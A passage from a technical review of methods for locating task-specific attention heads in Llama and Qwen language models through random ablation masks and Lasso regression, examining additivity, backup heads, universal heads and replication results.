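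The damage from removing components can level off before a model reaches the floor. Bair and colleagues report diminishing returns from removing more of the top mathematics heads. Removing the first lowers accuracy by 28.1 points, and removing the next four lowers it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8. The model still gets 30.1% of the problems right after that, so it has not reached the floor. The second head may be weak, or it may overlap with the first. The rise from the second head to the fifth is also odd, because in an additive model with a correct ranking each head would add less than the one before. Either the ranking is wrong or these heads do more damage together than separately, and telling which would require measuring the damage from removing each head alone.

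Researchers who mask words in a model's input can raise p further, but Butler and colleagues gave every mask the same probability, which means p = 0.5 and suits a Fourier version of the expansion. Their Lasso's predictions stopped improving as they added masks. This is expected from the algebra, since at p = 0.5 a linear model explains only two-thirds of the variance from either of the example pairs, however much data it has.

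### When the score is a curve applied to a sum

A floor on the score is a mild violation of additivity, because the heads' contributions may still add up inside the model even though the score is not a linear function of their sum. Accuracy can also be nonlinear near its maximum, because a small loss of confidence often leaves the answer unchanged.

Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The Generalized Lasso with Non-Linear Observations*, prove that the Lasso can cope with this kind of distortion under certain conditions. In their model, each measurement is

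y = f(a · x),

where x is the unknown list of effects, scaled to length 1, a is a row of the measurement matrix, and f is a curve that nobody needs to know. It may be random or have jumps. The entries of a are independent draws from a bell curve. Their version of the Lasso minimises the squared error subject to a limit on the L1 norm, and its error is at most a constant times

(σ√d + η)/√M,

where M is the number of measurements and d is about k log(N/k) for a list with k non-zero entries. The error is the distance of the estimate from μx, a rescaled copy of the true list. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the heads. For the bound to be this good, the limit on the L1 norm has to match that of μx.

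The three constants depend on the curve f. If g is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then μ is the average of f(g)g, which for a smooth curve equals its average slope. The constant σ is the typical size of the gap between f(g) and the straight line μg, and η is the typical size of that gap multiplied by g. The Lasso recovers the direction of x from on the order of k log(N/k) measurements even when each measurement records only whether a · x is positive or negative, in which case μ is about 0.80 and σ about 0.60.

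The result is less reassuring for backup heads. A backup pair also fits the model, with a curve that stays flat when one head is off and drops when both are off. But when the curve is flat over nearly all the values the masks produce, μ is tiny, so the error is large compared with the signal.

The proof also relies on the design being Gaussian. Any combination of Gaussian entries that is uncorrelated with a · x is also independent of it. Plan and Vershynin use this to show that the gap between the measurement and the line μ(a · x) acts as noise uncorrelated with every column of the matrix, even though it depends on the matrix. A Gaussian design would multiply each head's output by a different random amount in every evaluation, whereas an ablation mask only switches heads on or off.

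With on–off masks, part of the conclusion still holds. A head that has no effect in any combination still gets a coefficient of zero, because its removal is independent of everything that affects the score. But the coefficients of the heads that matter are no longer proportional to their contributions. Suppose heads A, B and C contribute 2, 1 and 1 to some quantity, and the score falls by 30 points once the mask removes at least 2 of it. Removing A alone is enough, whereas B and C must be removed together. If each head is removed independently with probability p = 0.02, the coefficient of A is 30(1 − p²), or about 30, and those of B and C are 30p(1 − p), or about 0.6. A's coefficient is therefore 51 times B's, although its contribution is only twice as large.

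Assuming a single curve is also restrictive. If f is strictly increasing, a head's single damage determines its contribution to the sum, so two pairs of heads with the same single damages must have the same joint damage. The model is therefore wrong if one pair is super-additive and another pair with the same single damages is sub-additive.

### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

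Gong and colleagues prove their result about dormant backups with a small construction. Let q be 1 when a primary head is on and 0 when it is off, and let a be the same for its backup. The part of the output that the pair controls is

q + (1 − q)a.

With both heads on, this expression equals 1. Switching off the backup leaves it at 1, and its slope with respect to a is 1 − q, which is zero. An equally active head that does not appear in the formula has the same slope and also causes no damage when removed, so the two are indistinguishable in the intact model. With the primary off, the expression reduces to a, and the backup controls the whole output. Removing the primary alone also causes no damage, so removing one head at a time misses both.

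This proof covers scores computed from the intact model, so it doesn't apply directly to random masks, some of which remove both heads. But a set in which no mask removes both has the same limitation, and at p = 0.02 most sets of 100 masks are like this.

A second result concerns what researchers learn by removing the primary heads deliberately. If S is the set of primaries and u is a candidate backup, then

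D(S ∪ {u}) − D(S) = D({u}) + Σ_s I(u, s) + Σ_{s<s′} I(u, s, s′) + …,

with the sums running over members of S. The proof is to expand both terms on the left and cancel everything that doesn't involve u. Gong and colleagues state it for the model's full list of output scores, and the same algebra holds for a single score.

The right-hand side resembles the formula for β_i, except that the interactions are not multiplied by powers of p. Marichal and Mathonet's version allows a different probability for each player, and the conditional test corresponds to probabilities approaching 1 for the heads in S and 0 for the others. For the backup pair, the conditional test gives 40 points, compared with 0.8 from the random masks.

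The test needs two evaluations per candidate plus two that all candidates share. With five primaries in Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 2,040 evaluations. Testing every pair of a primary and a candidate would take 5,095 and miss the triple interactions. However, the test returns only the total, so a positive pair interaction and a negative triple interaction can cancel, and the total doesn't show which primary the candidate backs up.

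Combining the two ideas would take less compute: run a second set of 100 random masks with the heads from the first search permanently off. A backup to one of those heads would then show its full effect in each of the two masks that remove it. But the first search has to find the primary head, which it can do only if the backup compensates imperfectly. The second search would also start much closer to the floor, because a model that has lost its top five mathematics heads has only 30 points left to lose.

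### When interactions have to be small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on one kind of interaction. They consider a component and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without going through the component. For a head, the bypass consists of the incoming stream and the other heads in its layer. They run the model on two inputs and mix the results, so that the component and the bypass can each take their values from either input. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of changing the component depends on which input the bypass comes from, and it satisfies

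|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature).

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and the curvature is the largest magnitude of the score's second derivative with respect to the stream over the region between the four combinations. Changing the bypass can affect the component's influence only by changing the slope of the score, and the slope changes by at most the curvature times the size of δ_B. If the rest of the network responds linearly over that region, the interaction is zero, however large the two changes are.

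The bound helps explain why some benchmarks make additivity look safer than it is. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from human-written code, because the correct answer is then known in advance. Tracr gives each variable separate directions in the residual stream, and most operations respond to the component and the bypass independently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A method that assumes additivity could do well on these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

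The same argument applies to knocking out two heads in one layer, since both read the same input and add their outputs at the same point. Their interaction is at most the product of the sizes of their outputs times the curvature of the later layers, so two heads with small outputs cannot be strong backups for each other unless that curvature is very large. This is also a reason to replace a head's output with its average instead of zero, because the average is the fixed value with the smallest mean squared distance from the output.

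The bound is limited in two ways. First, it needs a smooth score, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. Accuracy on a set of questions jumps whenever an answer flips, so its curvature is undefined at those points. Second, in Llama 3.1 8B, 97% of head pairs span different layers, and removing the earlier head also changes what the later one computes.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives an exact formula for the part of the interaction that arises between two layers. The formula adds up how much weakening one component changes the effect of weakening the other, over every degree of weakening from none to complete removal. Getting a usable bound from it requires a limit on how much the attention layers in between can amplify a change. Khemais derives such a limit for a single attention head and finds no violations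 at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, but does not extend it through a stack of layers. For most pairs of heads, measuring the interaction therefore still requires removing both.

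## Experiments that recover task-specific attention heads from random knockouts

The recovery theorems do not establish whether 100 masks are enough for a real model. Bair and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama and Qwen families. It usually finds the dominant head when a task has one, but the other four heads it lists are much less reliable. Its success is also weaker evidence for additivity than it seems.

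### The search procedure

Bair and colleagues accept that networks are non-linear, so they assume additivity only for small changes to the intact model, where they expect interactions to be "dominated by their first-order additive effects".

The search starts with a score for the model, such as its accuracy on 100 benchmark questions. The researchers choose a number of masks and a mask rate, then draw the masks by independent (Bernoulli) or balanced (stratified) sampling. They score the model under each mask, fit a Lasso regression to the scores and take the five heads with the most negative coefficients. They exclude a few universal heads, whose removal harms performance on almost every task, so that the list contains only task-specific heads.

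They then repeat the process with different settings, and recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks, each at mask rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. Each setting produces five heads. They switch off all five, score the model on the same 100 questions, and keep the setting that lowers the score most. Finally, they run the model with those five heads off on the full benchmark and on four general benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

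The experiments cover four capabilities. GSM8K tests mathematics, and MBPP tests coding with short Python problems. Bair and colleagues wrote their own tests for swearing and rhyming. The swearing test has 12 prompts, such as a request for a list of words to filter out of a website. Its score is the number of profanities in the answers as a percentage of the intact model's count. The rhyming test has 113 prompts. The search uses only six of the swearing prompts and 50 of the rhyming prompts.

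### What removing five heads does

The table gives each model's score when intact and its average score with five attention heads switched off. The average is taken over repeated searches. For mathematics on Llama 3.1 8B, there were four searches, each with a different random sample of questions.

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 100 → 27.0 | 41.6 → 8.9 |
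| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 100 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 100 → 20.0 | 65.5 → 47.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 100 → 78.2 | 29.2 → 11.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 100 → 38.8 | 38.9 → 11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 67.4 | 56.6 → 26.5 |

Accuracy on GSM8K falls by 40.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 60.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while the average score on the general benchmarks falls by about one point on each. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowers GSM8K by only 6.0 points and MBPP by 1.2. Some of the other lists of heads are less task-specific. Removing either the coding heads or the rhyming heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowers the general average by between three and four points, mostly because HellaSwag falls by nine or ten.

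Setting a head's output to zero can give the rest of the network inputs it never receives in normal use, which might exaggerate the damage. Bair and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B with their averages instead of zeros. GSM8K accuracy still fell by 36.3 points, so most of the damage comes from losing the information in those heads.

With all heads intact, the Qwen 14B model scores only 45.8% on GSM8K, compared with 82.6% for the 7B model, and the 3B model beats both on MBPP. The largest model is unlikely to be that much worse at school mathematics, so the scoring probably also penalises something else, perhaps the format of the answers. If so, some of the heads on these lists may matter for the format rather than for the mathematics or the code. That could explain why removing five heads reduces the 14B model's coding score to exactly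 zero.

Testing the heads on a second benchmark is a better check on whether they serve a capability. Bair and colleagues switched off the GSM8K heads and tested the models on Arithmetic, a set of calculations without word problems. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 25.1% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.3% to 14.7% on Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 51.7% to 49.7% on Llama 3.2 1B.

This may be because the published GSM8K and Arithmetic lists have two heads in common in each of the two larger models but none in the 1B model. Coding shows a similar weakening in smaller models. Knocking out the MBPP heads lowers the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by 16.7 points on the 8B model, 4.0 on the 3B and 2.0 on the 1B.

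### The two heads that read the numbers

The two heads on both lists in Llama 3.1 8B are L15H13 (layer 15, head 13) and L16H21, counting from zero. Other researchers had already found them using a different method.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a different calculation, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards the other answer. Very few heads had much effect. A circuit of six heads and the MLPs accounted for 96% to 98% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20 heads.

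Three of those heads belong to the circuits for all four operations. L16H21 attends to the first number, L2H2 to the operator and L15H13 to the second number. Each copies information from the position it attends to to the end of the prompt, where later MLPs compute the answer. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that L16H21 and L15H13 play the same roles when the model adds three numbers, and that another head, L15H3, attends to the third number.

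Bair and colleagues published seven lists of mathematics heads for Llama 3.1 8B, using different search methods and both benchmarks. All seven lists include L15H13 and L16H21. A random list of five heads would include these two about once in 52,000 tries. The stratified list for GSM8K also includes L13H18, which is in Nikankin and colleagues' multiplication circuit. This agreement is the strongest evidence that random masks can find heads with an identifiable function.

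The match is incomplete, since L2H2 is not on any of the seven lists. The two methods can disagree. Replacing a head's output with its value from another calculation tests whether the head carries the details of the current calculation, whereas setting the output to zero tests whether the model can do without the head. The models also differ, but probably not by much for this purpose, since Mamidanna and colleagues built a cut-down network for arithmetic from Llama 3 8B, and the same cuts worked about as well on Llama 3.1 8B.

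### Comparison with exhaustive search

Bair and colleagues compared their method with the full greedy search and with a one-shot version that tests each head once and keeps the five whose removal lowers the score most. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full search takes 5,120 evaluations and the one-shot version takes 1,024. The table shows how many points the score fell when the five heads chosen by each method were switched off. The number of masks is in brackets, and the last column is the average from the repeated searches.

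| Task | Greedy | One-shot greedy | Bernoulli masks | Stratified masks | Stratified, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) | 40.6 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) | 18.3 |

On GSM8K, 100 stratified masks did as well as testing every head once (one-shot greedy). But that tie depends on one favourable run. The average over repeated stratified runs is lower than the figure in the comparison for all four tasks, and on GSM8K it is seven points below one-shot greedy. This doesn't show that the exhaustive searches are seven points better, because they might also do worse on average if repeated with other questions.

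On swearing and rhyming, removing five heads does about as much damage on average as removing one head alone. Removing only L11H2 cuts swearing by 81.8 points, and removing only L0H29 cuts rhyming by 18.6. All four methods rank those heads first. The stratified lists share no other heads with either exhaustive search, so for each task the stratified method has found one important head and four whose importance is doubtful.

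The disagreement has other causes besides compression. Across the four tasks, the stratified lists and the full greedy lists each share seven of 20 heads with the one-shot greedy lists. Later rounds of a greedy search test heads with the earlier picks already switched off. Accuracy on 100 questions also has a standard error of four or five points, which is enough to change the ranking of minor heads under any search method.

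Bair and colleagues also measured recall, the fraction of the important heads that the method finds, using the one-shot ranking as the truth. For the top two heads, recall is 0.50 with 100 masks, or one of the two on average, and 0.67 with 300. The result for 100 masks fits the earlier calculations, in which each head is off in only two masks and noise alone can produce an apparent effect of more than 20 points.

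The damage from knocking out five heads together is a poor guide to whether their individual coefficients are right. On GSM8K, one-shot greedy, Bernoulli masks and stratified masks all select L15H13, L16H21 and L13H18. One-shot greedy and the Bernoulli search both rank these three at the top, but the stratified search puts L16H21 fourth and L13H18 fifth, behind two heads that are not on the one-shot list. The Bernoulli search therefore did better on ranking, but knocking out its five heads does nine points less damage than knocking out the stratified five, because its other two heads matter less.

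Coding is a clearer example, because both exhaustive searches rank L24H31 first but both kinds of random mask rank it third. Removing only the head that the stratified search ranks first lowers the score by 1.4 points, compared with 16.0 points for removing all five heads.

The claim of up to 50 times fewer evaluations compares 100 masks with the 5,120 evaluations of the full greedy search. It leaves out the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three mask rates takes 1,800 evaluations, nearly twice the 1,024 of one-shot greedy and about a third of the number for full greedy. If the smaller searches reused masks from the 300 at the same rate, the total would fall to about 900, only slightly below one-shot greedy.

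Fixing the settings in advance would give the full saving, but the best settings differ between tasks, even within one model. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues chose 100 masks at 2% for mathematics, 200 at 1% for coding and 100 at 5% for rhyming. Trying nine settings also gives the search nine chances to find the dominant head, and the validation step then selects a setting that found it. With one setting and a recall of 0.50, the results would probably be worse than the published ones.

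### Whether the damages add up

Bair and colleagues argue that the linear approximation is valid because the method based on it "reliably finds task-specific heads". But at a mask rate of 2%, a linear fit also finds heads whose damages are far from additive, provided the heads depend on each other and don't back each other up. The two heads that read the numbers are probably an example.

Removing L15H13 alone lowers GSM8K accuracy by 28.1 points. No published figure exists for L16H21 alone, but the greedy search picked it first, so removing it did at least as much damage as removing L15H13 on the questions used for that search. If the effects were additive, removing both heads would lower accuracy by at least about 56 points. The Bernoulli list contains both heads and three others, and removing all five lowers accuracy by 39.5 points. Unless removing the other three raises accuracy a great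 deal, removing the pair must lower it by less than 40 points.

The scores from removing one to five heads support the same conclusion. The brackets in each row of the table show the additional head removed, assuming that Bair and colleagues removed the heads in the order they list them.

| Heads off | GSM8K | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 100 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 50.4 (L15H13) | 18.2 (L11H2) | 46.9 (L0H29) |
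| 2 | 47.8 (L16H2) | 25.0 (L26H7) | 37.2 (L9H10) |
| 3 | 44.7 (L12H12) | 9.9 (L14H12) | 33.6 (L20H1) |
| 4 | 38.9 (L16H21) | 4.7 (L1H1) | 28.3 (L14H12) |
| 5 | 30.1 (L13H18) | 14.6 (L8H15) | 31.0 (L23H4) |

L16H21 comes fourth and adds only 5.8 points of damage. If the two heads that come between it and L15H13 contribute the same few points regardless of the others, L15H13 and L16H21 together account for about 34 points.

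This is inferred, not measured. L16H21 ranked first on a sample of 100 questions, and removing it may lower the full-benchmark score less than removing L15H13 does. But for the two effects to be additive, removing L16H21 alone would have to lower the score by no more than about 11 points, and a head with so small an effect would be unlikely to rank above one whose removal lowers it by 28. The documentation for the released code, locuslab's *llm-components*, includes a command that runs GSM8K with both heads off, but gives no scores. Running the full benchmark once with only L16H21 off and once with both heads off would show whether the effects are additive.

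We should expect sub-additive damage from these heads because a sum needs both numbers, which makes the heads a serial pair. Mamidanna and colleagues' results contain a clearer case. In their cut-down version of Llama 3 8B, only the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 carry information about the numbers to the end of the prompt. They removed those heads one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least damage.

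After 61 removals, the network still solved 64.5% of three-number additions with L15H13, L15H3 and L16H21, one head for each number. Removing L15H13 next cut accuracy by 56 points, to 8.5%. This was the least damaging choice, so removing either of the other two instead would also have cut accuracy by at least 56 points. The three individual losses therefore sum to at least 168 points, but removing all three heads cut accuracy by only 64. Part of this gap arises because a model that scores 64.5% can't lose more than 64.5 points.

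The failure of additivity has little effect on the search. Even if the interaction between L15H13 and L16H21 is −20 points, it lowers each coefficient by only 0.4 points at a mask rate of 2%. Noise and overlapping masks better explain why the stratified search ranks L16H21 fourth. The interaction does matter for predicting the effect of removing a whole set of heads by adding up their coefficients.

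A third head, L18H18, may be an example of the more harmful failure, in which the search misses a backup. The full greedy search picks it third on both GSM8K and Arithmetic, after removing L15H13 and L16H21. It is not in the top five of the one-shot search on either benchmark, or on any of the lists from random masks. This could happen if L18H18 takes over part of the work when the other two heads are missing. Alternatively, removing L18H18 may always do the same moderate amount of damage, while competing heads matter less once those two are gone. Four evaluations could distinguish these explanations by measuring the damage from removing L18H18 with the other two heads on, and again with them off.

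The swearing score does not fall steadily as more heads are removed. It rises from 18.2 to 25.0 when the second head is removed and from 4.7 to 14.6 when the fifth is. Removing the five heads from the one-shot search cuts swearing by only 59.9 points, less than removing L11H2 alone, even though the other four ranked among the most damaging when tested one at a time. Strong interactions could produce these reversals. A more mundane explanation is chance, since the whole test has 12 prompts and the search used six. With so few prompts, choosing the most damaging heads out of a thousand would mostly pick heads that looked damaging by luck. The rise at the end of the rhyming column is about three prompts out of 113.

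Bair and colleagues interpret the flattening of the GSM8K scores after the first head as support for sparsity, but sub-additive damage would also flatten them. A short list of heads may therefore reflect their dependence on each other as well as their small number. In a summary for general readers, they write that five heads "can be responsible for a model's ability to do math", but Llama 3.1 8B still solves more than a third of the GSM8K problems without those heads.

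### Later experiments

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent replication. Quirke tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Damage was measured as the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, which reflects small losses of confidence that accuracy misses and can keep falling after accuracy reaches zero. The main search removed heads directly and ranked them by how much more their removal hurt performance on one kind of problem than on any other. It found a set of five task-specific heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and problem type.

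Quirke then checked how many of these heads random masks would find. The first run used 256 stratified masks, each removing 32 heads, and replaced the Lasso with orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a list by repeatedly adding the head that best explains what the current list leaves unexplained. Because removing 32 heads might damage the model too broadly, Quirke added a second run of 1,024 masks with eight heads each. For Llama, both designs remove each head eight times, whereas Bair and colleagues' search for mathematics heads removed each head twice.

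The masks recovered the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen, L23H12, and the top head for digit problems in Llama, L28H19, but not all of the top-five sets. This result matches the pattern in Bair and colleagues' lists and suggests that a few more masks would not correct the lower ranks. The second run used as many evaluations as it would take to test each of Llama's heads once.

The two sets of results for Qwen 2.5 7B don't match well. Bair and colleagues list five GSM8K heads for that model, three of them in the first layer, and L23H12 is not among the five. One of the first-layer heads, L0H0, is Quirke's leading head for clock-time problems, and another, L0H25, is also on Bair and colleagues' rhyming list. Both lists could be right, since the tasks and scores differ, but which heads count as a model's "mathematics heads" evidently depends on how researchers test mathematics.

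Quirke also measured the damage from knocking out each of the 31 subsets of each top-five set. One head dominates in some cases, such as arithmetic in Qwen, while in others, such as digit problems in Llama, the damage comes from the five heads together. A search that reliably finds only the strongest head is therefore adequate when one head dominates but misleading when the damage depends on several.

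Even a correct list of important heads doesn't establish what they do. In Qwen, removing the five clock-time heads lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Quirke took the leading head's output from a time-addition problem and inserted it into a time-subtraction problem. This raised the score for the addition answer by 1.209, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But inserting an output from a problem with the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338, so the head seems to carry general context rather than the choice of operation.

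In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), two of whom were on the original team, looked for heads whose removal improves accuracy. They removed each head on its own in three models of about three billion parameters each, kept the ten whose removal gave the best scores, and then tried removing every pair and triple of those ten, 165 in all. They scored the chosen set on questions that the search had not used. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was on Arithmetic, where SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

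They tested heads one at a time instead of using random masks. Each test on Arithmetic, HellaSwag and BoolQ used 2,000 questions, compared with 100 in the compressed sensing search. Most of the gains are only one to three points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise with 100 masks. They also note that testing heads individually may not find the best combination, and call for search methods that account for interactions.

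Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a toy model with three heads and two tasks. The correct answer on task A does not depend on an input U, which is either 1 or −1, while the correct answer on task B includes the term aU, where a is a fixed number. The model cannot treat U differently in the two tasks, so the best it can do across both is to include aU/2 in its answers. They prove that training from small initial weights concentrates this term in particular heads. Removing the term reduces the squared error on task A from a²/4 to zero but raises it on task B from a²/4 to a². Training can therefore reach the best overall result and still leave a head that harms one of the tasks, although nobody has shown that this happens in the language models.

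These gains also matter for the estimate that removing both number-reading heads lowers accuracy by less than 40 points, because that estimate assumed that removing the other three heads on the Bernoulli list does not help much. The effects of removing the two heads could be additive only if removing those three raised GSM8K accuracy by about 17 points. That is more than the largest gain Nguyen and colleagues found when they deliberately looked for heads whose removal helps, though they used smaller models and other benchmarks.

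## One-at-a-time knockouts and the evidence for sparsity

Researchers can test sparsity without assuming additivity by switching off one head at a time and measuring the damage. The Lasso tries to estimate these same single-head effects from random masks. A few heads usually stand out, but switching off some of them breaks nearly every task. In some tasks no heads stand out, and the many small effects are hard to measure.

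Knocking out one head at a time misses backup heads, because the heads they back up are still on. It also misses small effects because of sampling noise. A test of 100 questions is too small to distinguish a head whose removal lowers accuracy by one percentage point from a head whose removal has no effect. Even on the full GSM8K test, with 1,319 questions, accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

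### Early pruning results

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English-to-French translation model by removing, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing a head changed the score by a statistically significant amount in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

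The model is less sparse than this suggests, because it could not do without the other 88 heads. When Michel and colleagues removed heads in order from least to most important, as estimated, the translation model's performance dropped sharply after about 20% of its heads were gone. In BERT, an early language model, the limit was about 40%.

The published single-head effects do not add up to the effect of removing several heads together. The 96 changes sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU points, so an additive model predicts that an encoder with no self-attention would translate better. Keeping only one head in the first layer lowered the score by at least 1.3 points, whichever head was kept, while the additive model predicts a gain of about 0.1 points from keeping only the most important head.

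Importance also becomes concentrated in fewer heads during training. When heads were removed from a smaller translation model after one or two passes through the training data, its performance fell in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. But they kept training the encoder while a penalty closed the heads, so the remaining ten could learn to do what the others had done. Ten heads can be enough, but the other 38 may still have mattered in the original model. The heads that remained longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word.

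### Concentration in larger models

Some recent results fit the sparsity assumption very well. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how a Llama model reads a cultural norm in its input. The experiment blocked the norm in each of 128 heads separately, then in the eight with the largest effects together. Blocking those eight raised the rate of what the study calls resistance in the model's answers from 18.0% to 46.5%, almost matching the 47.0% from blocking all 128. Blocking eight random heads gave 20.5%. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied neurons and concluded that capabilities are localized in this sense but individual facts are not.

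Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed the same token earlier, are less concentrated. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five clearest induction heads cut the benefit models get from repetition by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The lowest figures, 3.6% and 4.7%, came from GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found six induction heads in a model with 124 million parameters but 11 weaker ones in Pythia 410M. Removing three of those 11 cut Pythia's accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%, and removing all 11 cut it to zero. These Pythia knockouts are weak evidence because the starting accuracy was so low, but that doesn't affect the count of heads.

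Removing five heads lowers the GSM8K score by 69% in the 1B Llama model, 62% in the 3B and 52% in the 8B, so the relative loss shrinks as the models get larger. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities more, but they base this on the number of points lost, and larger models have more points to lose. The two larger Llama models also have more heads, so five is a smaller fraction of the total. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports a similar decline with size in OLMo, another family of language models, where removing one first-layer head changed about 15% of the output tokens in the 1B model and about 5% in the 7B.

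### Universal heads

In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads that cause the most damage when turned off one at a time are the three universal heads that Bair and colleagues exclude from their lists. This damage has little to do with any particular task. The table gives the model's score with each of these heads turned off.

| Test | Intact | L0H31 off | L1H29 off | L1H31 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 69.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
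| Arithmetic | 85.3 | 82.7 | 0 | 0 |
| MBPP | 58.4 | 32.8 | 0 | 44.8 |
| HumanEval | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 67.8 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

Knocking out either L1H29 or L1H31 alone removes about 77 of the model's 78.5 points on GSM8K, nearly three times the loss from knocking out the strongest maths head. Without L1H29, the model often repeats one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answers every MBPP problem with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. The term "universal" is loose, because L1H31 is irrelevant to MMLU despite being essential for arithmetic, and none of the three universal heads matters for rhyming.

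Bair and colleagues found universal heads in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. These heads are consistent with sparsity as a mathematical assumption, since only a few entries in the list of knockout effects are huge.

Excluding universal heads from the final list doesn't undo their effect on the measurements. With 100 masks at a mask rate of 2%, about four masks would remove L1H29 or L1H31, and the model would score close to zero on GSM8K under those masks, whatever else they removed. So about 8% of the other heads would lose one of their two measurements. Once researchers know which heads are universal, they could leave them on in every mask.

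Removing individual neurons can do even more damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72B model made it collapse completely. The number of neurons needed varies greatly between models. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), removing five neurons was enough to break LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, but InstructBLIP, a similar model, did not break until at least 1,200 were removed.

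### Hazardous knowledge and multiple-choice heads

For some abilities, there may be no small set of important heads to find. Bair and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Neither greedy search nor random masks found a small set of heads whose removal did much damage. Removing the five heads from the balanced masks lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. The knowledge may be spread over many heads, or it may be in the MLPs, which these searches never switch off. Backups could also be compensating for the removed heads.

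In the smaller Llama models, removing a single head can sharply lower scores on some benchmarks. Removing L0H14 from the 3B model lowers WMDP biology by 41.1 points and MMLU by 36.7, which leaves both near the 25% expected from guessing. Removing only L0H16 from the same model, or only L0H22 from the 1B model, has almost the same effect. These heads may be needed for choosing an answer letter rather than for storing knowledge of biology. Removing them barely changes the score on ARC Challenge, which also has multiple-choice science questions, and evaluation software commonly scores MMLU and WMDP by the letter of the chosen option but ARC by the text of the answer.

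The evidence for the 3B model comes from the separate tests of L0H14 and L0H16. The published WMDP lists for that model can't be used, because they are identical to the lists for the 8B model and include heads in layers 29 and 31, while the 3B model has only 28 layers.

### The tail of small effects

Compressed sensing can tolerate many small effects, but its accuracy depends on their total. In the random-head control on Llama 3.1 8B, knocking out five heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 ± 5.8 points, or about 1.2 per head. If the losses were additive at that rate, knocking out the 1,019 heads outside the top five would lower the score by more than 1,200 points, but the intact model scores only 78.5. Either the 1.2-point average is too high, or the losses from these heads must overlap heavily.

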